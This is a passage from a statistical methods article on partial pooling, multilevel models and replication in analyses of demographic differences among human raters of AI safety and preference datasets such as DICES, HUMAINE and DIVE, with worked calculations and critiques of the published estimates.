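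The critical effect size is the easiest of these to add to a table of group comparisons, because calculating it doesn't require assuming a true gap size. For two groups of 25 judging one item, it is about 28 points. If the true gap is 15 points, the estimate will either be non-significant or be nearly twice the true size or more.

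## Multilevel models that share information between groups

Small groups often produce extreme estimates by chance, and the gaps between groups that reach significance are usually larger than the true differences. A multilevel model reduces both problems by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average, and it moves the estimates for the smallest groups furthest.

### Three estimates for one group

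Suppose raters as a whole prefer a model in 50% of comparisons, but the ten raters in one group prefer it in 70% on average. Using only the group's own data gives an estimate of 70%, which is unbiased but noisy. Treating all raters as a single population gives 50%, which is precise but ignores how the group may differ from other raters. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two.

How far in between depends on two standard deviations. Let τ be the standard deviation of the groups' true values around the overall average μ, and σ the standard deviation of individual raters around their group's true value. The mean of n raters, y, then has a sampling variance of σ²/n. If the analyst gives the group's own mean a weight w, the estimate is:

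wy + (1 − w)μ

Its error has two parts. The sampling error in the group's mean counts with weight w, and the group's true distance from the overall average counts with weight 1 − w. Over many groups, the average squared error is:

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

Raising w increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight is:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

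If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, Bayes' theorem gives the same estimate, with a standard error of √w × σ/√n.

If τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the weight with ten raters is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.004) = 0.38, and the estimate is 50 + 0.38 × 20, or about 58%. With 100 raters, the weight is 0.86 and the estimate is 67%. This value of σ is realistic for DICES-350, where raters' individual unsafe rates would have a standard deviation of about 20 points if ρ is 0.2 and 30% of verdicts are unsafe.

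| Raters | Weight on own mean | Estimate | Typical error, own data only | Typical error, overall average | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 58% | 6.3 points | 5.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 25 | 61% | 62% | 4.0 points | 5.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 86% | 67% | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 1.9 points |

When a group has fewer than 16 raters (σ²/τ²), the overall average is typically closer to the group's true value than the group's own average is. If each person gives a single yes-or-no verdict, σ is about 0.5, and the average from a group of ten would get a weight of 9%.

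### Estimating how much groups differ

In practice τ is unknown. An analyst can estimate it by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance between groups, as Lum and colleagues did. If the result is zero, however, every group's estimate equals the overall average. A Bayesian model instead gives τ a prior, a distribution over the values considered plausible before seeing the data, and averages over the values that fit the data reasonably well.

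A handful of groups is too few to estimate τ precisely. In the "lynching tree" conversation, the corrected standard deviation between White, Black and all other raters was 15.7 percentage points. If τ is 15.7 points, the White and Black groups each get a weight of about 73%, and the 34-point gap between them shrinks to about 24. But the data from these three groups are also compatible with a τ of 8 points, which would shrink the gap to 14, or of 30 points, which would leave it at about 30. Estimating τ from many conversations together gives a more precise estimate, provided that the groups differ by similar amounts on all of them.

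### Homan and colleagues' models of DICES

Homan and colleagues fitted their multilevel models to both DICES samples together, which gave 101,286 verdicts by 252 raters on 1,340 conversations. They coded each verdict as 0 for safe, 1 for unsure and 2 for unsafe, and assumed that it depends on an underlying scale of perceived unsafety with two thresholds:

perceived unsafety = rater effect + conversation effect + demographic terms + noise

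Their simplest model leaves out the demographic terms. The "linear" model adds race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. The "intersectional" model also lets the effects of the other four attributes differ by race. A second series of models replaces the phase with experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was, available for 656 conversations. One version lets sensitivity to that harm vary by rater.

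These models partially pool raters and conversations but not demographic groups. Each rater effect comes from a common distribution whose spread the model estimates, so the estimated effect for a rater with few ratings moves towards the average. Each racial group has a separate coefficient with its own prior, and the model estimates no τ across the groups. A small group therefore gets a wide interval, but its estimate barely moves towards those of the other groups.

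Homan and colleagues describe the priors on these coefficients as Student's t distributions (bell curves with heavy tails) with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5, but their published results suggest that the scale was 1. Some combinations, such as South Asian raters in the second phase, apparently contain nobody, so their estimates should reproduce the prior. The 95% interval for that combination runs from −3.3 to 3.2, which matches a scale of 1, whereas a scale of 2.5 would give about ±8. The published table gives the combination an odds ratio of 0.999, which a reader could mistake for evidence of no difference.

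By a rough calculation, pooling the racial groups would have moved the Indigenous estimate about a quarter of the way to the average. In the linear model, the coefficients of the eight groups have a standard deviation of about 0.53 on the underlying scale, or 0.49 after subtracting sampling error, and raters within a group have a standard deviation of about 0.90. With these values, the formula gives each group's own estimate a weight of 93% for the 48 White raters, 74% for the ten Indigenous raters and 67% for the seven in a group labelled "Other". The shrinkage is modest because the racial groups differ considerably in this model, partly due to South Asian raters being much more likely to call conversations unsafe.

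### What the model comparison supports

To compare models, Homan and colleagues used the expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts a verdict that it has not seen. Higher values are better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| All conversations, no demographics | −56,412 |
| All conversations, linear | −47,374 |
| All conversations, intersectional | −47,349 |
| Harm-rated conversations, linear | −26,554 |
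| Harm-rated conversations, linear, own sensitivity to harm for each rater | −26,514 |
| Harm-rated conversations, intersectional | −26,548 |
| Harm-rated conversations, intersectional, own sensitivity for each rater | −26,510 |

Adding demographics hardly changes how well the models predict a single verdict on average. The score appears to improve by 9,000, but it is a sum over verdicts, and the models with race leave out the 44 raters who did not report theirs. Those raters are about a sixth of the total, and the score shrinks by about the same fraction.

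The intersectional model scores 25 points better than the linear one on all conversations, using 49 more coefficients. Homan and colleagues reported no standard error for this difference and concluded that the two kinds of model had roughly the same predictive power. They preferred the intersectional version because it shows how attributes combine. On the harm-rated conversations, allowing sensitivity to vary by rater improved the score by about 40 points, while adding the race interactions improved it by only 4 to 6. Raters differ in how strongly they react to harmful content, but their race explains little of that variation.

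This measure is also a weak test of demographic terms. It holds out one verdict at a time, so the model has usually been fitted to hundreds of other verdicts by the same person and can already estimate how strict that person is. Holding out whole raters would test whether race or gender helps predict a new rater's verdicts, as a claim about a group requires.

### Ten Indigenous raters and a group of seven

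The "Other" group consisted of four raters who identified as Middle Eastern or North African, two who preferred not to state their race and one who chose "Other". Homan and colleagues merged these seven raters to protect their anonymity. They called the difference between this group and White raters robust, reporting a 96% probability that the group is more likely to give a verdict other than "safe" and an 89% probability that the difference is large.

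The published odds ratio is 2.6, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 8.28. In percentages, a White man has about a 14% chance of calling a typical first-phase conversation unsafe or unsure, and his counterpart in the "Other" group has a 44% chance. If the first figure is held fixed, the interval for the second runs from 11% to 85%. The 96% is the probability that the difference is above zero and provides almost no information about its size.

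The estimate also describes fewer than seven people. In a model with interactions, the coefficient for a group applies to people in the reference categories of the other attributes, here college-educated men in the first phase. In the linear model, which averages over gender and education, the odds ratio falls to 1.67, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.30. Even a precise estimate would be hard to use, because the group combines Middle Easterners with people who declined to answer the question and so doesn't correspond to any real population.

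A 96% probability of a positive difference roughly corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.08. The model has seven race coefficients. If they were independent and no group differed from White raters, at least one would reach that level about 44% of the time. Pooling is supposed to guard against this, but the model did not pool the race coefficients.

The linear model gives firmer evidence about the ten Indigenous raters, with an odds ratio of 2.27 and an interval from 1.24 to 4.23. The evidence about education is much weaker. Homan and colleagues called it "staggering" that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were 3.12 times more likely than White raters to report unsafe content, but the interval for that interaction runs from 0.79 to 15.7. If the model's other coefficients are held at their central estimates, the chance that a man in this group gives a verdict other than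 "safe" could be anywhere from 23% to 99%. With so few Indigenous raters, one or two people could determine the result.

The finding that Indigenous raters react more strongly to harmful conversations has better support. The effect has a 99% probability of being positive but only a 23% probability of being large. Its interval became about a quarter wider when Homan and colleagues allowed raters in the model to differ in personal sensitivity. The wider interval is better because the estimate of the group's average sensitivity depends on ten people rather than on thousands of verdicts. Homan and colleagues also noted that the category combines very diverse Indigenous peoples.

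### HUMAINE

HUMAINE, presented in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), applies partial pooling to demographic groups. In the study, 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or declared a tie on four aspects of the conversation and overall.

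The researchers recruited participants from 22 groups, or strata. Each country had three age bands and four ethnic groups, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The strata overlap, since a participant can be both Hispanic and aged 18 to 34, and these counts fit the published total of about 24,000 comparisons only if each comparison counts towards about two strata on average.

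The 28 models form 378 pairs, so a stratum has an average of only five to seven comparisons per pair. The actual numbers are less even because an algorithm favoured pairings whose outcome was most uncertain. Petrova and colleagues therefore fitted one model to all the data. It extends Bradley–Terry scores by adding ties and demographic adjustments. The advantage of model i over model j, for a given participant, is:

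η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3

Here θ is a model's baseline score and u is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities of a win for i, a tie and a win for j are proportional to e^η, ν and e^−η, where ν reflects how often people declare ties.

Participants made an average of 1.02 comparisons each, based on the published totals. So although the model has no rater term, repeated judgements by the same person are hardly a concern, unlike in POPQUORN, where they made the standard errors too small.

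### Weighting to census shares

Strata of similar size make groups easier to compare, but the sample then doesn't match the population. Petrova and colleagues corrected for this with post-stratification, which weights each group's estimate by its share of the population. Suppose a model's win rate is 60% among people under 35, 50% among people aged 35 to 54 and 40% among people 55 and over. A sample with equal numbers from each group gives an average of 50%. If the three groups make up 25%, 30% and 45% of the population, the weighted average is 48%.

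HUMAINE applies the weights separately to the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. Neither country's census records political affiliation, so the shares for politics must come from another source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first after weighting, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

Weighting corrects for how many people from each group took part, but not for which people did. If people over 55 who do paid online studies are more comfortable with technology than others their age, giving them more weight doesn't make them typical of their age group. Weighting also doesn't make a small group's own estimate more precise. A group that makes up 4% of the population gets only 4% of the weight in the part of the weighted score that includes it, so a developer who wants to know what the group prefers still needs a separate estimate for it.

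### The prior on differences between groups

HUMAINE has a separate τ for age, ethnicity and politics on each of the five questions. Each τ has an exponential prior with a rate of 12, which gives a mean of 0.083 and a 5% chance of a value above 0.25. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the company's account of an earlier release, compares τ to a volume control. If age groups show strong and consistent patterns, τ for age is large and the adjustments stay large; otherwise, τ is small and the adjustments shrink towards zero.

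The prior favours small differences between groups without excluding substantial ones. If a model wins half its decisive comparisons against an opponent overall, its win rate in a typical group differs from 50% by about 2.4 percentage points when τ is 0.083, and by about 7 points when τ is 0.25.

A stratum with 2,240 comparisons has about 160 that involve any given model, so the standard error of that model's win rate within the stratum is about 4 points. The formula for w gives the stratum's own data a weight of about 25% if τ is 0.083 and 75% if it is 0.25. Twenty-eight models and several groups per attribute provide a fair amount of information about τ, so the data probably largely outweigh the prior. Refitting the model with other rates would show whether they do, but Petrova and colleagues report no such check.

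### How firm are the shifts in rank?

Petrova and colleagues' main finding about groups is that preferences differ most by age. They averaged the absolute differences between each model's rank in a group and its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age, 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. For example, Mistral's magistral-medium ranked first among US participants aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

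The text gives these averages without intervals. Sampling error also produces shifts, which don't cancel out because the measure uses absolute differences. If the models' scores are spread as in the earlier Bradley–Terry calculations, unpooled rankings from strata of this size would move by about two places on average even if every group had identical preferences. The published shifts for ethnicity and politics are smaller, which suggests they come from pooled estimates and that pooling removed much of the noise.

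Shrinkage makes it harder to compare the three attributes, because an attribute with a smaller τ is shrunk more. Suppose that groups' true win rates for a model vary by 4 points for age and 2 points for ethnicity, and that the standard error in each group is 4.2 points. The table shows the standard deviation that an analyst would see between groups:

| | Age | Ethnicity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
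| True values | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 |
| Unpooled estimates | 5.8 points | 4.7 points | 1.2 |
| Partially pooled estimates | 2.8 points | 0.9 points | 3.2 |

Noise makes the attributes look more alike in the unpooled estimates, and shrinkage exaggerates the differences between them in the pooled estimates. The method may therefore be part of the reason that shifts by age appear to far exceed those by ethnicity and politics. Comparing the estimates of τ, with their intervals, would be better because τ describes the variation between true values.

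The order of the two smaller attributes, ethnicity and politics, is not reliable. In the earlier release, which covered 27 models, Prolific described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups, but the later figures reverse that order. Age came first in both releases, but they probably share most of their participants. Prolific also wrote that demographic differences in the earlier release were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

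Tie rates provide simpler evidence of a difference by age, without relying on any prior. Participants aged 18 to 34 declared ties in 9.7% of comparisons, and those aged 55 and over in 12.5%. With about 4,400 comparisons per age band across the two countries, the 95% interval for this gap is roughly 1.5 to 4.1 percentage points. The gap shows that older participants were less decisive, but not that they favoured different models.

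All three HUMAINE researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells participant recruitment to AI developers. One of its sales pages, *Validate your AI models with real-world testing*, advertises more than 200,000 people and over 300 filters for choosing among them. Evidence that demographic groups prefer different models is good for that business. The company has released the data, so independent researchers can add the missing intervals and try other priors.

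### Adding attributes together

HUMAINE's statistical model adds together separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, with no terms for combinations of them. If young Black participants liked an AI model but older Black participants disliked it, and other ethnic groups showed no such pattern, the statistical model would average the two groups and miss the difference. Pooling cannot capture these patterns in a model without interaction terms, contrary to Petrova and colleagues' suggestion that it absorbs some of them.

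One study tested the additive assumption by comparing the observed tie rate for each combination of two attributes with the rate predicted by adding their separate effects. Interactions accounted for 7% to 41% of the variance between combinations in the United States and 29% to 50% in the United Kingdom. The researchers took this as a sign that ethnicity and politics in particular combine in ways that separate effects don't capture.

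Sampling error could explain most of the interaction effects on tie rates. The largest US interaction was 2.0 percentage points, but the smallest US combinations have about 170 comparisons each, which gives a tie rate near 10% a standard error of 2.3 points. The largest UK interaction was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity. Black supporters of Reform UK made only 26 comparisons, so the standard error of their tie rate would be about 6 points. Petrova and colleagues acknowledged that sparse combinations may inflate the UK figures. Tie rates are also an indirect test of whether groups' preferences differ, since two groups can declare equally many ties while preferring different models.

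Combinations of all three attributes had a median of 105 comparisons, and Petrova and colleagues left them out to avoid fitting noise. Partial pooling can include them with less of that risk. Each combination gets its own adjustment on top of the additive effects, and a separate τ controls how large these adjustments are. If combinations add nothing, τ shrinks and the result is close to the additive model. The same structure would suit the 30 combinations of race, gender and age in DICES-350, though with so few raters in each, most estimates would stay close to the additive prediction.

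### Can pooling replace corrections for multiple comparisons?

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that the multiple comparisons problem can disappear entirely in a multilevel model. Classical corrections widen each estimate's interval without changing the estimate, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other, so noise is less likely to produce a large gap between them.

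In the earlier example of ten groups of 25 raters with no true differences, the highest and lowest groups differed by 31 points on average. If a multilevel model estimates τ at 3 points, each group's own estimate gets a weight of about 8%, and the gap shrinks to 2.5 points. Gelman, Hill and Yajima note that the gain is largest when groups vary little, which is also when false findings are the greatest worry.

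Pooling also makes it harder to show that a small group differs from the overall average. With τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the mean of ten raters must lie 20 points from the overall average before its 95% interval excludes that average, compared with 12.4 points without pooling. The 20-point threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.0016, which is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests. For a group of 100, the corresponding p-value is 0.035, so pooling raises the threshold very little for large groups.

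Unlike Bonferroni's, this threshold doesn't rise with the number of groups. If the true group values follow the assumed distribution, the pooled estimate is right on average, even for a group the analyst picked because it was the most extreme. The evidence about Latine women would therefore not weaken just because the same paper also tested age groups.

The guarantee covers only comparisons within the model, so it doesn't protect an analyst who fits several models and reports the most striking one. Pooling also doesn't limit the chance of at least one false finding, so an analyst who needs that limit must still apply a formal correction.

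### When pooling hides a real difference

Partial pooling is most accurate on average across groups, but its estimate can be far off for a group that really is unusual. Suppose that a group's true win rate is 70%, the overall rate is 50% and τ is again 0.05. With ten raters, the pooled estimate will average 58%, and its 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 3% of the time, compared with about 95% for an interval from the group's own data.

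That case is extreme, because a τ of 0.05 makes a true difference of 20 points almost impossible. But even for a group whose true rate is 60%, two standard deviations from the average, the pooled interval contains that rate only about 74% of the time. Intervals for groups near the average contain the true rate more than 95% of the time, which brings the overall rate across groups to 95%.

Pooling also understates real differences mainly for minorities. In the original example, a large group and a small group with the same true difference get estimates of 67% and 58%, so a developer looking for the groups with the most distinctive preferences will tend to overlook the small ones. An estimate from the small group's data alone, however, is usually further from the truth. If missing a real difference would have serious consequences, the remedy is to recruit more people from that group, because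 no estimator makes ten raters as informative as 100.

The formula also treats the groups as alike before the data come in, even when there is good reason to expect one to differ, such as Black Americans' likely reaction to a joke about lynching. The analyst can add that knowledge to the model, for instance by letting groups differ more on conversations about race. Black raters' gap on one such conversation would then move towards their average gap on similar conversations instead of towards zero. The analyst can also replace the normal distribution of group values with one that has heavier tails, so that the estimate for a group with strong evidence of a large difference shrinks less. With ten raters, though, the evidence is rarely strong enough for this to help.

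### Checking how much depends on τ

Since the result can depend heavily on τ, an analyst should repeat the calculation with different values, or refit the full model with different priors. Here is the original example again, with a group mean of 70%, an overall rate of 50% and σ = 0.2:

| τ | Estimate with 10 raters | 95% interval with 10 raters | Estimate with 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 52% | 48% to 56% | 60% |
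| 0.05 | 58% | 50% to 65% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 64% | 54% to 75% | 69% |
| 0.20 | 68% | 56% to 80% | 70% |

When a group has ten raters, the assumption about τ largely determines whether the group seems to differ from everyone else, but with 100 raters the assumption matters only if τ is very small. If an analyst publishes the group's raw mean and number of raters beside the pooled estimate, readers can see how much pooling changed the estimate and redo the calculation if they consider the chosen τ unreasonable.

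## Whether reported group differences hold up across analyses and datasets

A statistically significant gap between two small groups is more likely to be real when real gaps are common. Suppose an analyst makes 100 comparisons between groups of 25 raters, and ten of the pairs truly differ by 20 percentage points. With 29% power, the analyst will detect about three of the ten. Four or five of the 90 identical pairs will also appear significant at the 5% level, so only about 40% of the significant gaps are real. If half of the pairs truly differ, about 85% are real.

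Replication helps most when real differences are rare. If the analyst repeats the study with new raters and keeps only findings that are again significant in the same direction, about 88% of the remaining findings are real, even when only ten pairs in 100 truly differ. Most of the real differences will also fail this test, because the second study has the same low power.

In medicine, Wallach and colleagues (2017) examined 117 claims from 64 trials that a treatment worked differently in some group of patients (*Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials*). Only 46 of the claims were supported by a statistically significant test. Later researchers had tried to corroborate only five of those 46, and all five attempts failed. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, since zero out of five is compatible with a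 true rate as high as 43%.

Subgroup claims about people who rate AI outputs have had even less follow-up. In DICES, the closest thing to a check is two analyses that share some raters.

### Two analyses with 104 raters in common

In DICES-350, Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant age pattern but some significant results for racial groups. Homan and colleagues reported a strong age effect across both DICES samples and little effect of race alone. All 104 raters in the first analysis are also in the second, where they make up 41% of the raters and gave 36% of the verdicts.

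The two teams disagree about age mostly because they measured different things. Homan and colleagues modelled how often people call conversations unsafe. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured agreement, which barely changes when one group is moderately stricter than another. Suppose the youngest raters call 33% of conversations unsafe and the oldest call 21%, with the same variances as in DICES. Agreement within each group (alpha) would be about 0.20 and 0.18, and agreement between them (XRR) would be about 0.18. Random groups of this size differ more than these values do, so an agreement test would usually miss a 12-point gap in the averages.

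The multilevel model can also miss differences between groups, because it assumes that raters vary equally within every group. It doesn't distinguish a deeply divided group from a cohesive one with the same average.

The age effect is less secure than it seems, although Homan and colleagues called it unequivocal. For a White, college-educated man in the first phase of data collection, the published coefficients imply about a 24% chance of rating a typical conversation unsafe or unsure if he belongs to Generation Z, 11% if he is a millennial and 9% if he is older. One passage of the paper reverses the direction of the effect, but the paper's coefficients, figure and discussion all show younger raters objecting more.

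The published interval for the age gap is too narrow for the number of raters. With 64 raters in the youngest group and 117 in the oldest, differences between individuals should give the gap a standard error of at least 0.14 on the model's underlying scale, but the interval implies 0.07. For gender, the published and expected standard errors roughly match.

The most likely explanation is in the table of raters, where the age groups add up to 254 people although there were only 252. Two people who took part in more than one phase may have a different age group recorded in each. The model assumes that each person's strictness stays constant, so it would attribute any change in these two people's verdicts to age, and they would largely determine the estimate. Refitting the model without them would show whether this explanation is right.

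Reading the coefficients correctly removes most of the disagreement about race. The table gives odds ratios relative to White raters, with 95% intervals. Values above 1 mean more "unsafe" verdicts.

| Group | Linear model | Intersectional model |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 3.08 (2.17 to 4.39) | 1.27 (0.82 to 2.00) |
| Indigenous | 2.27 (1.24 to 4.23) | 1.18 (0.48 to 2.98) |
| Latine | 1.28 (0.89 to 1.86) | 0.81 (0.45 to 1.44) |
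| Black | 1.14 (0.78 to 1.70) | 0.83 (0.46 to 1.48) |
| East Asian | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77) | 0.87 (0.36 to 2.07) |

Race makes a considerable difference in Homan and colleagues' linear model, which contradicts their conclusion from the intersectional model that race has little effect on its own. The race coefficients are smaller in the intersectional model because they describe only college-educated men in the first phase, and other terms capture the rest of each group's difference.

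The two analyses still don't find differences for the same racial groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a difference for Latine raters, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the Latine intervals in the table all include 1. Chance alone could explain the mismatch between the analyses.

### Do both analyses find the same race and gender effects?

Both teams report that race and gender interact, but mostly in different groups. Homan and colleagues found the clearest interactions among Asian women, with East Asian women less likely to call conversations unsafe and South Asian women more likely, although the interval for South Asian women includes no difference. Four of the five groups that stood out for Prabhakaran and colleagues consist of White, Latine or Black raters, for whom Homan and colleagues' multilevel model shows no clear effect of gender.

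The remaining group, Asian women, had unusually low agreement with one another (an alpha of 0.073 among nine raters). Prabhakaran and colleagues used a single "Asian" category, so the nine may include both East Asian and South Asian women. In DICES-350, the multilevel model estimates that an East Asian woman has about a 25% chance of giving a verdict other than "safe" on a typical conversation, and a South Asian woman about 92%.

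Combining East Asian and South Asian women in one group would lower alpha substantially. If five of the nine women were East Asian and four South Asian, the DICES variances imply an alpha of about 0.10, compared with about 0.18 for a group whose members were similarly strict. The model's estimates for East and South Asian men are closer together, and the same calculation gives a mixed group of men an alpha of 0.17, compared with the published value of 0.193 for Asian men.

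The low cohesion among Asian women could come from grouping South Asian women with other Asian women. Reanalyzing the public data would show whether it does, if the data record which of the nine women are South Asian. That reanalysis would not be a replication, because both analyses would use the same women's judgments.

### The collection phases in DICES

The largest differences that Homan and colleagues found were between phases of data collection. They collected the verdicts in three rounds:

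| Phase | Conversations | Raters | Where the raters lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 96 | India and the United States |
| 2 | The same 990 | 96, of whom 13 had taken part in phase 1 | India and the United States |
| 3 | 350 new ones | 104 | United States |

South Asian raters called 63% of conversations safe in phase 1 and 11% in phase 3. These figures are model estimates for a typical conversation, and they probably describe women, since the coefficients give roughly 80% and 24% for men. Homan and colleagues contrasted them with the share of conversations that White raters called *unsafe*, which rose from 7% to 13%. The share that White raters called safe fell from about 89% to 81%.

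Phase 3 contained more conversations that experts considered unsafe, so Homan and colleagues suggested, as an exploratory hypothesis, that raters of colour are more sensitive to unsafe content. Their second set of models, which directly estimates how much more strongly South Asian raters react to harm than White raters do, makes this an unlikely explanation for most of the South Asian shift. Even if every phase 1 conversation had been benign and every phase 3 conversation extreme, the extra sensitivity would account for only about an eighth of the extra shift.

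Recruitment is a more plausible explanation. The South Asian raters in phase 1 were probably nearly all in India, while those in phase 3 all lived in the United States. The width of the interval suggests that phase 3 had only about ten South Asian raters. The comparison is therefore between two groups of raters in different countries who judged different conversations. The model has no term for country, so the coefficients for race and phase include any effect of living or working in India.

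Phases 1 and 2 offer a cleaner test, because the conversations were identical. For college-educated men, the model's estimated chances of a verdict other than "safe" are:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 14% | 7% |
| Black | 10% | 18% |

The gap between Black and White raters changed direction even though the 990 conversations were the same, so the change must come from who took part, how the team ran the task, or chance.

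Homan and colleagues put the probability that the change is real at nearly 100%, but here too the interval is narrower than separate groups of this size could produce. The model probably relies heavily on the 13 people who took part in both phases, perhaps only one or two of whom were Black. If one such person became stricter the second time, the model would count it as a change in how Black raters judge. Letting each person's strictness vary between phases would give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

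An analyst can't fully separate these influences after the data are collected. Recruiting every group through the same channels at the same time and assigning conversations at random helps keep them separate from the start. If the collection needs several phases, having a few dozen people judge items from all of them would show how much the task itself has changed. With existing data, fitting a model to each phase separately at least shows whether a group difference appears in more than one phase.

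### An independent check with images

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) tests some of the same claims on a larger dataset with different raters and items. About 630 people judged 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. Each person rated about 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

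These ratings are from DIVE, which has 30 groups of about 21 people each. *Whose View of Safety?* reports the same agreement results, apart from rounding, so the two papers amount to one study, not an independent replication.

For harm to themselves, women gave an average score of 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, the widest gap between ethnic groups. Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the probability that a random rating from one group is higher than one from another, where 0.5 means no difference:

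| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z above Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The reported p-values were below 0.01 for every attribute and both questions. The tests adjusted for other attributes and for topic, but apparently not for correlation among the 50 ratings from each person. If a quarter of the variance in scores lies between raters, the gender and ethnicity gaps are still about four standard errors from zero for harm to self, but less than two for harm to others. The age gap is less than one standard error from zero even if every rating is treated as independent, so its reported significance is hard to explain.

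The well-supported differences are modest. A probability of 0.57 corresponds to a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If 30% of one group called a conversation unsafe, a shift of that size would mean that 39% of the other group did. If true differences are about this size, an observed gap of 34 points between groups of about 25 people is probably mostly noise, unless there is a specific reason to expect a larger gap on that item.

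How people use the scale could also explain part of the difference. Mishra and colleagues point out that some raters favour the ends of a scale while others tend to give certain scores, so two people can give different scores to an image they find equally harmful.

For agreement, Rastogi and colleagues used the same index, the GAI, as the DICES-350 analysis. The number of raters per group below assumes an even split of 630 people:

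| Grouping | Groups | Raters in each | Significant GAIs, uncorrected | After Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 315 | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 3 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 126 | 2 | 1 |
| Gender with age | 6 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender with ethnicity | 10 | 63 | 4 | 0 |
| Age with ethnicity | 15 | 42 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 41 | | 12 | 3 |

All three surviving results concern Black raters: the whole group (1.12), Black millennials (1.29) and Black members of Generation Z (1.38). The result for the whole group is the best evidence in these datasets that a racial group has a partly distinct view of safety. Even so, when XRR is adjusted for rater consistency, the correlation between Black raters' average judgements and everyone else's is about 0.92, compared with 0.99 for White raters. For Black members of Generation Z it is about 0.84, but that estimate is based on only 42 people.

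The five combinations of race and gender that stood out in DICES-350 mostly do not stand out in the same way here. An asterisk marks p < 0.05 before correction:

| Group | GAI in DICES-350 | Raters | GAI for images | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.262* | 9 | 1.02 | 63 |
| Latine women | 1.196* | 12 | 1.03 | 63 |
| Black women | 1.130* | 16 | 1.12* | 63 |
| White women | 0.752* | 16 | 1.14* | 63 |
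| Asian women | 0.540* | 9 | East Asian 1.05*, South Asian 1.15* | 63 each |

Only the result for Black women recurs in the second set of results. White men, whose GAI was the only one in DICES-350 to remain significant after correction, are unremarkable there. White women and Asian women went from unusually divided to slightly more cohesive than chance would predict. Every value is closer to 1 in the second set, where the groups are larger, as expected if small samples had exaggerated the first.

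Rastogi and colleagues concluded that group differences for images are distinct from those for text. They may be right, since people could well react differently to a picture than to a chatbot's reply. But if most of the DICES-350 results were noise, the new results would fail to match them anyway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the same people to judge both images and conversations, or a larger sample to judge conversations.

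The evidence on age is also unsettled across datasets. No age group has a significant GAI after correction in DICES-350 or in the image data. In D3, which has more than 4,000 raters, Prabhakaran and colleagues found GAIs of 1.07 for people aged 18 to 30 and 0.85 for those aged 30 to 50, both significant after correction. These departures from 1 are too small to detect in a study with a hundred raters.

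The choice of images also calls for caution, because Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images on which five trained experts had disagreed with each other or with the person who submitted the image. This is a sensible way to study disagreement, but it makes differences between raters look more common than they are among ordinary images.

The selection also affects a comparison between experts and the public. For about a quarter of the images, most experts chose "safe" but the diverse raters found the image unsafe, whereas in DICES the experts tended to be stricter. Rastogi and colleagues considered whether images are more open to interpretation than text. However, their selection rule raised the share of images that fewer than three of the five experts had called unsafe from 47% to 76%. Choosing images partly for their "safe" votes would produce some of this pattern even if experts and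 the public had the same standards.

### How much of the variation demographics explain

An attribute can shift a group's average but predict little about any one person's judgement. In the image data, ethnicity accounts for a little over 1% of the variance in individual scores and gender for a little under 1%, assuming those scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

The 28% of variance that Homan and colleagues reported for DICES looks much larger, but it is the share explained by the fixed effects in their linear model, which include the phase of data collection as well as demographics. The published coefficients imply that race accounts for about 9% of the variance on the underlying scale, or about 4% without the South Asian raters, most of whom were probably in India. Sampling error inflates both of these estimates for race.

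Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, also found that demographic and similar attributes explained less than 10% of the variance in people's judgements of subjective qualities such as offensiveness, across a range of datasets. The language models they tested for imitating these people are now dated, but the result for human judgements doesn't depend on the models.

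Raters' values seem to say more about their ratings than their demographics do. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) used a language model to write a short description of each rater's values from a sample of that rater's own ratings. Clusters of raters with similar descriptions explained the variation in ratings better than the most predictive demographic groupings did.

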